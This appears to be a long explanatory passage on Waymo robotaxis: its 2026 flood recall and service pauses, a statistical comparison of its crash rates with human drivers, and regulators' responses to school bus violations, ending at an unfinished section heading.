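Reports differ on when service stopped. Sundeen wrote that Waymo started pulling vehicles off the road on April 24, but according to the filing, that is the day Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. WMMO reported that the pause began on April 20, which fits the other early coverage. The pause came during Fiesta, the city's spring festival, about three weeks after Waymo began serving the airport.

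Waymo's cars had already had trouble with water before the April 20 flood. About two weeks earlier, another empty car got stuck in San Antonio near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, according to *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (Clayton, 2026). In Phoenix, floodwater had trapped cars with passengers inside, including during a storm the previous September that led Waymo to stop service there for three days. The company therefore knew about the hazard before it invited its first San Antonio riders.

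### Why is standing water hard for a driverless car?

People can't see how deep muddy water is, so they guess from the height of the curb, the wheels of the car in front or their memory of a dip in the road, and they often guess wrong.

Waymo's sensors have the same problem. Smooth water reflects most lidar pulses away from the car, so a flooded patch can appear as a gap in the three-dimensional picture. A few pulses may bounce off the water, hit a wall and return the same way, which can make the wall appear below the road. Cameras record reflections of the sky or headlights, and a thin film of rain can look much like two feet of water, especially at night. Radar waves also bounce off the surface, so they don't measure the depth either.

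A detailed map could help a car estimate the water's depth if it includes the height of the road. If the water's edge is two feet higher than the bottom of a dip, the water at the bottom must be about two feet deep, unless the flood has washed away some of the pavement. Waymo has not said whether its cars make this calculation.

But the map can also mislead the car when a road floods. The car can still locate itself accurately from buildings, poles and signs, and the map shows an open lane ahead. The software has to treat flooding as a special case because a flat sheet of water, unlike a stalled truck, has no shape that the car can recognize as an obstacle.

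The car then has to decide how to respond to the water. Most water on roads is shallow, and a car that stops for all of it will block traffic or risk being hit from behind. Futurism's *Call of the Puddle* described footage of a Waymo stopping for a shallow puddle on a busy road in Austin. Slowing down is reasonable when the water is only a puddle, but it is dangerous to do no more than that in a flood. That may be why the car in San Antonio slowed without stopping, but Waymo left the cause of the defect blank in its filing.

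### Why low-water crossings make San Antonio riskier

Some San Antonio roads dip through a creek bed instead of crossing it on a bridge. These low-water crossings are dry for most of the year, but a storm upstream can flood one quickly, even when little rain has fallen nearby. The current then runs across the road and can push a car into the creek, whereas a car that enters water that is too deep on an ordinary flooded street will often just stall.

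Human drivers also misjudge flooded roads. In June 2025, flash floods in San Antonio killed 13 people, most of them after water swept vehicles off a road in the northeast of the city. Waymo can reduce the danger by marking on its map the crossings known to flood and avoiding them in heavy rain. But its cars all run much the same software, so a flaw that leads one car into a flooded street may lead others into different ones during the same storm.

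Waymo didn't say whether the car it lost in April was at a low-water crossing.

### What did Waymo recall?

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo described the defect as a risk that a car on a higher-speed road "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

The recall covered the driving systems of all 3,791 Waymo vehicles that could operate without a driver. It included the fifth-generation system in the Jaguars and the sixth-generation system in the Ojais. Waymo estimated that all 3,791 vehicles had the defect.

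Waymo had already put an interim remedy in place on April 20, the day of the flood, changing its maps and adding weather controls to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. FOX 4's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* quotes a company statement that described this as "limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur" and said Waymo was still working on "additional software safeguards". The interim remedy therefore made cars less likely to encounter a flood, but it apparently did not change how they would respond to one.

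Waymo had not finished the final remedy when it filed its report. In a letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. No such report seems to have become public by early December, so it is hard to tell whether the software Waymo introduced in September is the final remedy or another step toward it.

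### Why did the first fix fail in Atlanta?

On May 10, Clayton reported that Waymo was expected to resume service in San Antonio that week. Three days later, *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (Pope and Salazar, 2026) reported that the cars were driving themselves around the city again but would not carry passengers until further notice.

During the Atlanta storm on May 20, an empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded street in Midtown. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) described footage of a car in water almost up to its headlights. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that only one car had needed recovery and that the flood had delayed "a handful" of others.

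One of the riders was Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the paper, whose 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Her car first got stuck when it pulled over for safety into a flooded church parking lot. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for several minutes and then got out by itself. It got stuck again under a bridge, where it took the right lane although cars were getting through the shallower water on the left. The app estimated a 54-minute wait for roadside help, so Knudsen finished the trip in an Uber.

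Knudsen said that a customer service agent twice had to reverse the car manually. That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's statement to Senator Markey that its remote staff can't steer. The agent may instead have suggested a path backward that the car then followed, which would look the same to a passenger.

Waymo said the storm had developed too quickly. The company told AJC that its weather monitoring uses National Weather Service alerts, among other inputs, and that Atlanta had flooded before a flash flood advisory went out. The flooding also caught human drivers. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reported that debris had clogged the storm drains and that water had submerged several vehicles on the city's main freeway.

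This explanation is plausible, but it also shows that the first fix, restrictions based on forecasts and alerts, works only if Waymo knows about a flood before its cars reach it. Otherwise, the car has to recognize the water and stop. The car in April recognized the water but kept going, and Knudsen's car in May apparently did not recognize it in time, at least on the road where it was going at normal speed.

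The problem was also wider than the one Waymo had described to NHTSA, because the recall concerned higher-speed roads, not places like a church parking lot. Passengers can still get stuck in a parking lot, although the car is less likely to be swept away there.

At the time of the Atlanta flood, the interim restrictions had been in place for a month, and the software safeguards that Waymo had promised were still in development. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* wrongly described the incident as the failure of a software patch that Waymo had sent out less than two weeks earlier.

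### Did Waymo take its whole fleet off the road?

Besides San Antonio, Waymo stopped service in Atlanta and, by May 21, in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Texas pauses were a precaution against forecast storms, so cars had not necessarily got stuck in all those cities.

CultureMap San Antonio (2026) described a much wider withdrawal. It reported that Waymo pulled all 3,791 of its vehicles in response to the Atlanta flood, then gradually brought the service back over the summer in cities less prone to flooding, such as Phoenix and Los Angeles.

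*Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reported in late May that service on ordinary streets was unaffected in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Waymo had suspended freeway rides partly because of a separate problem with construction zones. It had filed the recall two weeks before the Atlanta flood, so the recall can't have been a response to the flood.

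San Antonio lost its service because Waymo chose to stop carrying passengers there, which the recall did not require. The word "recall" probably led to the mistaken belief that it did. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with defective software, which Waymo could change without bringing the vehicles in. Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026) reported that the company would send the fix over the air, as a phone maker does with an update.

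### Why did San Antonio wait so much longer than other cities?

Waymo never explained why San Antonio went without the service from April to September 2026. The recall that covered its San Antonio cars also covered cars in Atlanta, Dallas and Houston, but Atlanta had its service back before the end of May, and Dallas and Houston both opened to everyone in August.

The local roads are the most likely reason. San Antonio has many low-water crossings, where a wrong decision can destroy a car and kill a passenger inside. Waymo may have been willing to rely on weather restrictions in other cities while it waited for better software in San Antonio. The business cost was also small, since the local fleet had only a few dozen cars.

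Waymo's return in mid-September suggests that it was waiting for the software, or at least that it was confident enough to operate through the early-fall rain. San Antonio's rain tends to peak in late spring and again in early fall, so if the company had only been waiting for dry weather, it probably would have restarted in a safer month, such as July.

CultureMap San Antonio reported that when service restarted, Waymo's weather alerts reacted faster to heavy rain than before, and its cars were better at detecting floodwater and could change their route to avoid it. The company had also reviewed areas that might flood.

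Faster alerts address the problem in Atlanta, where the official warning came too late, and better detection would have helped Knudsen's car. But neither would necessarily have saved the San Antonio car, which detected the water and was driving in a storm that had already brought flash flood warnings to the area. The navigation change matters most for that car, if it makes a car stop or turn around when it can't judge the water's depth. Waymo has not published the rule its cars now follow or any test results.

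### Has the new software worked?

The best evidence so far comes from San Francisco, and it is mixed. Heavy rain flooded streets in the city on November 18, two months after the San Antonio restart. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused service at about 11 a.m., according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record, an online registry of incidents. Still, one car blocked traffic at the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole Streets, and another was out of action at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

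A car that stopped at the edge of deep water did what the April car should have done, even if it held up the traffic behind it, but one that stalled in the middle repeated the April car's mistake of driving in. It is unclear from the reports which happened at each place. Even after stopping safely, a car still has to turn around or get out of the way, and fire engines may need the same street.

Waymo was more cautious the following week, pausing its Bay Area service on November 23 before the next storms arrived, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. Pausing should keep cars out of floods however well the software drives, but it also suggests that Waymo does not yet trust the software to carry passengers through a bad storm. Riders in San Antonio may therefore lose the service on the wettest days of the year, when walking or waiting for a bus is least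 attractive.

### What does this mean for Tampa?

Tampa has fewer fast-flowing creeks than San Antonio, but it has heavy summer rain, low streets near the bay, and hurricanes. Using newer vehicles doesn't solve the problem, because the recall covered both the fifth- and sixth-generation Driver.

A hurricane is in some ways easier to handle, because forecasters usually track one for days, which gives Waymo time to stop the service and move its cars to higher ground. It would need to do both, because the service area includes waterfront districts, and in September 2024 Hurricane Helene pushed the water in parts of Tampa Bay more than six feet above normal high tide. Salt water can also cause fires in electric car batteries, sometimes long after the flood has gone down. Residents can't count on a Waymo to evacuate, because the service will probably stop before the storm arrives and the cars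 can't leave the service area.

Ordinary thunderstorms may be harder to manage. They are common on summer afternoons in Tampa, and a short, intense one can flood a street before officials issue an alert, as happened in Atlanta. Commuters can't rely on Waymo for the trip home if it pauses for every threatening storm. But if it keeps running, each car has to recognize deep water and stop in time, and that ability has the least public evidence behind it.

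High tides can flood low streets near the coast without any rain. Waymo seems to take tides into account, since KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026) attributed the November 23 pause partly to king tides, the highest of the year. A burst water main is not predictable the way tides are, and in May the company did not answer when the Atlanta newspaper asked how a car would respond to one.

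Waymo opened its Tampa service to everyone when the summer rainy season was nearly over. It was already operating in Miami in May, so it has some experience with Florida's weather. Its first full rainy season in Tampa will be the summer of 2027.

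## Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

On ordinary city streets, Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes that hurt people than human drivers do. In its latest figures, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Researchers outside the company, using different methods, also found a large advantage. However, all of this evidence comes from cities where Waymo has operated longer than in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, and there is too little of it to tell whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes.

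Waymo wrote on September 1, when the first public riders got access in San Diego and Tampa, that its Driver had "94% fewer serious injury or worse crashes" than human drivers. That figure covered 220.6 million miles through March 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported the newer figure of 95%, also in September.

### What do the latest figures show?

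The current release from Waymo covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, all without a human driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
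| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 13 | 286 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% (92–98%) |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and crash reductions that Waymo publishes. A confidence interval gives the range of results that chance could plausibly explain. Waymo shows its intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals in the table come from a Poisson calculation, the standard method for counts of rare events, which treats the human crash rate as exact.

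Waymo reports that its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, a reduction of 94.82%. That means human drivers would have had 58 such crashes (55 ÷ 0.9482), or 0.214 per million miles, while Waymo had three, or 0.011 per million miles.

The same calculation for Waymo's previous release also gives three crashes, against 50 expected. The reduction rose from 94% to 95% because the cars drove another 50.7 million miles without adding a serious crash to the count. The count could still change, because Waymo classifies an injury as serious only if a police report does, and it marks a case "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. Adding one crash would lower the reduction to 93%.

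The any-injury figure is less impressive but much firmer, because it rests on 183 crashes instead of three.

### How does Waymo make the comparison?

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies with automated cars to report crashes under a rule called the Standing General Order. Waymo draws its crash counts from these reports. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or the Waymo was legally parked, because police data on human drivers also exclude such vehicles.

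The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, counting only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates. It then makes two adjustments.

The first is for crashes that people don't report. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons a little unfavorable to its cars.

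The second adjustment is for location. People crash more often per mile in dense districts, where Waymo does much of its driving, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. For example, if Waymo drives 80% of its miles in a district where people have five injury crashes per million miles, and the rest in one where they have two, the benchmark is 4.4 per million miles, even if people in the county do most of their driving in the safer district.

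Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100. The second rate is the right one to compare with Waymo's, since Waymo counts only its own cars' miles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the national crash rate per mile makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

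### Which cities supply the miles?

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes: Waymo / expected | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo / human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 / 9.5 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 / 33 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 / 10 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 / 3.6 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% |
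| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 / 1.9 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo drove 89% of the miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. San Francisco affects the result more than its 30% share of the miles suggests, because its benchmark crash rate is so high that it accounts for more than half of the crashes expected from human drivers.

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Its cars do about as well in Phoenix as in San Francisco, but their injury rate is 71% below the human benchmark in Phoenix and 90% below it in San Francisco, because the human rate is higher in San Francisco. The reduction in one city is therefore a poor predictor of the reduction in another.

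The 100% reductions that Waymo reports for serious crashes in Austin and Atlanta are weak evidence by themselves. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. Austin's result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, where human drivers would likely have had about ten, and that difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

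### What have the main studies found?

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by a Waymo team, describes the method behind these figures. It covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%). No type showed a statistically significant increase. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found overall reductions of 85% in serious injuries and 92% in crashes with pedestrians.

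The current data have much the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, when 404 were expected. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, when 169 were expected, and rear-end crashes now make up almost half of all their injury crashes. A car can avoid many intersection crashes by watching for drivers who run red lights, but it can often do little about a driver approaching too fast from behind.

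The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents and removed those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or happened while a person was driving the automated car. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, which avoids having to estimate how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

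They judged 159 crashes to be definitely or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymos with no human driver, over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

The judgments are subjective, but there are good reasons to trust the overall result. Either at least two of the three researchers agreed on each crash or all three discussed it. They counted the "maybe" cases against Waymo. Police involvement rose with their ratings, from 16% of the crashes they considered unreportable to 68% of those they considered reportable.

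The estimates for specific types of crash are less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but that estimate is based on two crashes. Other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Waymo claims 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, but Teoh and colleagues had only three bicycle crashes, too few to tell whether the rate was higher or lower than for human drivers.

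*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types for cars with automated driving systems (ADS) and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage data. An AI model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into standard categories. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share for driverless cars, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share depending on the definitions. So did crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as in an unprotected left turn, though the AI's accuracy in identifying those is harder to check.

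Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times for each time they hit another vehicle. Among human drivers, the two are equally common. This ratio doesn't measure how often driverless cars crash, and the sample includes other companies' cars, but it fits the finding that Waymo's cars rarely run into the car ahead.

Insurance claims are another kind of evidence, and they depend more on who was responsible. In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims. Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* reported that Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, which were 88% and 92% below the baseline. The 92% figure is rough because it is based on only two claims.

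### Can you trust a company's study of its own cars?

Waymo has an interest in the result, and its employees wrote the most detailed studies. It also supplies the mileage data that outside researchers need. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) pointed out that companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and that the other operators keep their mileage private.

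Waymo replies that it publishes the data behind its results and that its methods have passed peer review. Anyone can check which federal crash reports it included. The mileage is harder to check, but Waymo's injury rate would match that of human drivers only if it had driven less than a fifth of the miles it claims. Hiding many serious crashes would also be difficult, since other drivers, police and lawyers would know about them.

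IIHS is independent of Waymo, but two of its researchers worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for studies like these, and Waymo quotes IIHS's chief research officer on its safety page. These ties seem a minor concern, because Teoh and colleagues published results that were awkward for Waymo. They found an advantage of only 35% in San Francisco and a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, although the Austin figure is based on just two Waymo crashes.

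### Is the average human the right benchmark?

The San Francisco result depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. Teoh and colleagues used drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland and other cities across the bay, while Waymo's cars were mostly in San Francisco itself. Police recorded about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles across that wider area. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71, or roughly 4.6 before adjusting for unreported crashes.

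Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the truth, because it compares drivers on similar streets. But it is also the higher of the two human rates, which makes San Francisco's 90% reduction look better than a broader comparison would. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is still about half the lower human rate, even though it includes minor injuries that the police may never have recorded. This comparison is rough because the two rates cover different years.

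Another criticism is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) called human driving a "way too low" bar. Waymo answers that its cars replace average driving, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The average is the right comparison for judging the effect on a city's roads, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo would reasonably want a comparison with their own driving.

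To match Waymo, that driver would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average. This is hard even for careful drivers, because the count includes crashes that other people cause. Some people may manage it, but no one can identify them from the published data.

Many riders would otherwise take an Uber. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human benchmark over about one million miles. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless service in 2023, had a significantly higher crash rate than the benchmark. The sample is old and small, but the difference is a good reason not to assume that every robotaxi company matches Waymo's results.

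Newer cars are also safer than old ones, partly because many can brake automatically. To account for this, the Swiss Re study compared Waymo with drivers of 2018 to 2021 models. Against these drivers, Waymo (2024) reported 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims, only slightly smaller reductions than against all drivers. So the age of human-driven cars explains little of the gap, though by late 2026 those models are no longer new.

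### Do empty cars make Waymo look safer?

Waymos often drive with nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be injured. In the IIHS crashes, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. Jang estimated that empty vehicles explained about 42% of the gap between driverless cars of all companies and human-driven cars in how often a crash injured someone. That estimate covers only injuries once a crash has happened, so it doesn't mean that empty cars explain 42% of Waymo's overall safety advantage.

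The IIHS counts allow a rough estimate of how much empty cars lower Waymo's injury crash rate. If crashes of unknown severity count as injury crashes, Waymo had 21, which is 75% fewer per mile than human drivers. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' crashes, Waymo would have had about 29, or 66% fewer per mile. Empty cars therefore account for some of the difference between Waymo and human drivers, but not most of it.

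Waymo's strongest reply is that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less common, and its own airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Empty trips also add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues noted that the extra driving could reduce or even reverse the safety benefit to a city. At current crash rates, however, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased.

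### What do the statistics leave out?

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate result. The lack of freeway data is less of a problem in the three new cities, where the cars don't use freeways. But people generally crash less per mile on freeways than on city streets, so Waymo's safety advantage could be smaller on a trip where a human driver would take the interstate.

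Slower roads could also explain part of the reduction in serious injuries. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's location adjustment should account for some of this difference, but Teoh and colleagues did not have the mileage data to correct for it. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) raised a similar caution, noting that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped.

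Fatal crashes are too rare to show firmly whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have had about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo counts deaths in its three "serious injury or worse" crashes, so it had at most three fatal crashes, unless a police report is still missing. The difference between three and six could easily be luck. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles, and it doesn't publish a separate death rate.

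Waymo points to simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its driving system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on assumptions about how everyone would have behaved, and the simulations can't include new kinds of crash that a driverless car might cause.

Crash data also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The April flood in San Antonio, for example, hurt nobody. A car that passes a stopped school bus or blocks an ambulance may also harm nobody inside it, and crash reports won't show that a patient reached the hospital late.

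Waymo's method also excludes crashes that its cars may have caused without touching anyone. For example, if a Waymo stops suddenly and the driver behind swerves into another vehicle, Waymo leaves the crash out. The human data have the same gap, so the comparison is fair only if both kinds of driver cause such crashes equally often, which nobody has shown.

A low crash rate can't be the only test of safety. Crash rates measure common harms well, but regulators need other evidence to catch a rare and dangerous fault before it hurts someone. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that, in general, studies adjusted for mileage are stronger evidence than raw incident reports but still depend on comparable places and conditions.

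### When will San Diego and Tampa have their own results?

Waymo leaves a city out of its comparison until it has driven enough miles there. In September 2025, it excluded Atlanta for this reason (Waymo, 2025), and it did so again in its release covering the period through December. Atlanta first appeared in the data through March 2026, when its total was 5.4 million miles.

For serious injuries, a comparison in a new city will need much more driving than that. Even if Waymo has no serious crashes there, passing the usual 95% test requires enough miles that human drivers would be expected to have about 3.7. Waymo has not published benchmarks for San Diego or Tampa, but a reasonable guess is 0.15 to 0.22 serious crashes per million miles, the human rates it uses for Los Angeles and Atlanta. At those rates, Waymo would need 17 to 25 million miles, or 25 to 37 million if it had a single serious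 crash.

How long a city takes to reach 17 to 25 million miles depends on the size of its fleet. In March, Waymo's cars nationwide averaged about 1,300 miles each per week. At that pace, 100 cars would need roughly two and a half to three and a half years, and 300 cars would need about a year. San Antonio's "few dozen cars" would need six years or more. A serious-injury figure for any of the three cities before late 2027 would be suspect unless the local fleet is large.

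Comparing injury crashes of all kinds will answer the question sooner. If human drivers in a new city have these crashes at a rate similar to that in Los Angeles, they would have about ten over four million miles. Waymo would have about three at its own Los Angeles rate, a difference just large enough to be convincing. A fleet of 100 cars could drive four million miles in seven months. Waymo could get a result faster by combining data from the new cities, but a good record in San Diego might then hide a problem in Tampa.

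### Do the results from older cities carry over?

Waymo's results elsewhere are a good starting point for estimating how safe its cars will be in the new cities, particularly for ordinary collisions. Its injury rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, even though their streets and human drivers differ greatly. Its cars also run much the same software everywhere. It would be surprising if they crashed less often than people in Los Angeles but just as often in San Diego.

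Insurers face the same problem when a company enters a new market. They often use credibility weighting, starting with results from elsewhere and giving the local record more weight as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this approach to driverless cars that move into new conditions. For now, the record in the three cities should count for very little, whether good or bad.

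Teoh and colleagues were more cautious, writing that their results "may not apply to future locations". The type of vehicle is one reason for caution, because Jaguars must have driven most of the 271.3 million miles. The older results therefore probably apply better to San Antonio's cars than to San Diego's Ojais.

Weather is the larger concern for Tampa. Only two of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, and Phoenix and California, which supply most of Waymo's miles, are dry for much of the year. Atlanta is a better guide to how the cars perform in heavy rain, but it accounts for just 3% of the miles.

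## Which driving failures have led regulators to act?

Besides the flooding behind the May recall, regulators have acted on three recurring failures. Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, gotten in the way of ambulances and fire crews, and entered freeway lanes closed for construction. Federal agencies are also investigating a car that hit a child near a school. The school bus and construction problems came back after Waymo updated its software to fix them. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides nationwide.

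The most serious incident reported in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa since the October opening was at a San Diego trolley crossing, where a car stopped on the tracks and backed out through a lowered gate.

### Stopped school buses

Education Week (2026) explained that every state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median. The bus signals them to stop with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped as they should, but then drove on while children were still getting on or off.

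NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo had passed a school bus in Atlanta on September 22. Austin's school district documented 19 school bus violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six others, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

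The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were traveling to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. Waymo had sent the district a letter on November 5 to reassure it about software updates, but five of the 19 violations came after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

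Waymo finished updating the affected cars on November 17 and filed a recall on December 10. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company acknowledged that cars "would proceed again" before a bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles with the fifth-generation Driver.

Waymo said the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers. That may be true, since Education Week cited an estimate that people illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. But a recall is supposed to remove a defect, and a car can still have a defect even if it outperforms the average driver.

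The violations continued on December 19, when a Waymo in Austin drove through the opposing lane as a child was getting ready to cross to a waiting bus. Two more followed there on January 12 and 14. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another on March 25.

### What happened in Austin on January 12?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends safety changes, but it can't order a company to make them. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a failure involving both the car and a person.

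The empty Waymo was approaching from the opposite direction when a school bus stopped to pick up students at about 7:55 a.m. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

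Senator Markey used this case to criticize Waymo's remote assistance. The Waymo had already done the right thing and would have stayed within the law if it had waited for the bus to leave, so the case is evidence that asking for help can make a car less safe. The agent who made the mistake was in Novi, Michigan, so the case doesn't count against using staff in the Philippines.

A stricter rule could prevent this kind of mistake by keeping the car stopped when its cameras show flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, regardless of the agent's answer. Waymo has said its cars can reject an agent's advice, but this one didn't.

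### Did the school bus recall work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the investigation from October 2025. The agency found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo said it had finished the update.

NHTSA's public filing does not give the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but the reported cases allow a rough minimum. Fourteen of Austin's 19 violations came before Waymo's letter of November 5, and the Atlanta case in September makes 15. If NHTSA counted all 15 and most incidents came after the update, then at least 16 came after it, for a total of at least 31.

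The update may still have reduced violations per mile, since the period after it was much longer and Waymo's fleet was growing. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March. This is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

The question matters most in San Antonio, where Waymo's Jaguars use the fifth-generation Driver that the recall covered. The recall did not cover the sixth-generation Driver in San Diego's Ojais, and it is unclear whether the newer system has the same weakness.

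### The child struck in Santa Monica

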